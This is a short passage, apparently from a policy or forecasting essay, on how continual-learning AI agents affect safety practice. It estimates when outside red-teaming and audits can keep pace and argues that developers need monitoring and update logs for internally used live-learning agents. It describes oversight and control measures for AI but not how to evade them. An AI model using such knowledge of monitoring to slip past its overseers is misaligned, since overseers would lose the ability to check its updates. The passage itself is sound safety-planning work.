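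Outside red-teaming and process audits will be late if shared updates arrive near the start of their range, and roughly on time if they arrive in 2029. Much of the delay would come from negotiating access and agreeing on standards, and developers and regulators can start both before any frontier model learns this way. Oxford Martin AIGI's view in January 2026 that there was still time to prepare is too optimistic for agents with written memory and for Composer's users.

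General products with live updates probably won't arrive before 2029, so the safety practices needed for them are not yet overdue. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies may keep freely learning agents mostly in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can test them. Customers would then keep most of the protection they have today, but staff would work with untested versions. Developers would therefore need monitoring and update logs for internal use before they sold a live-learning product.
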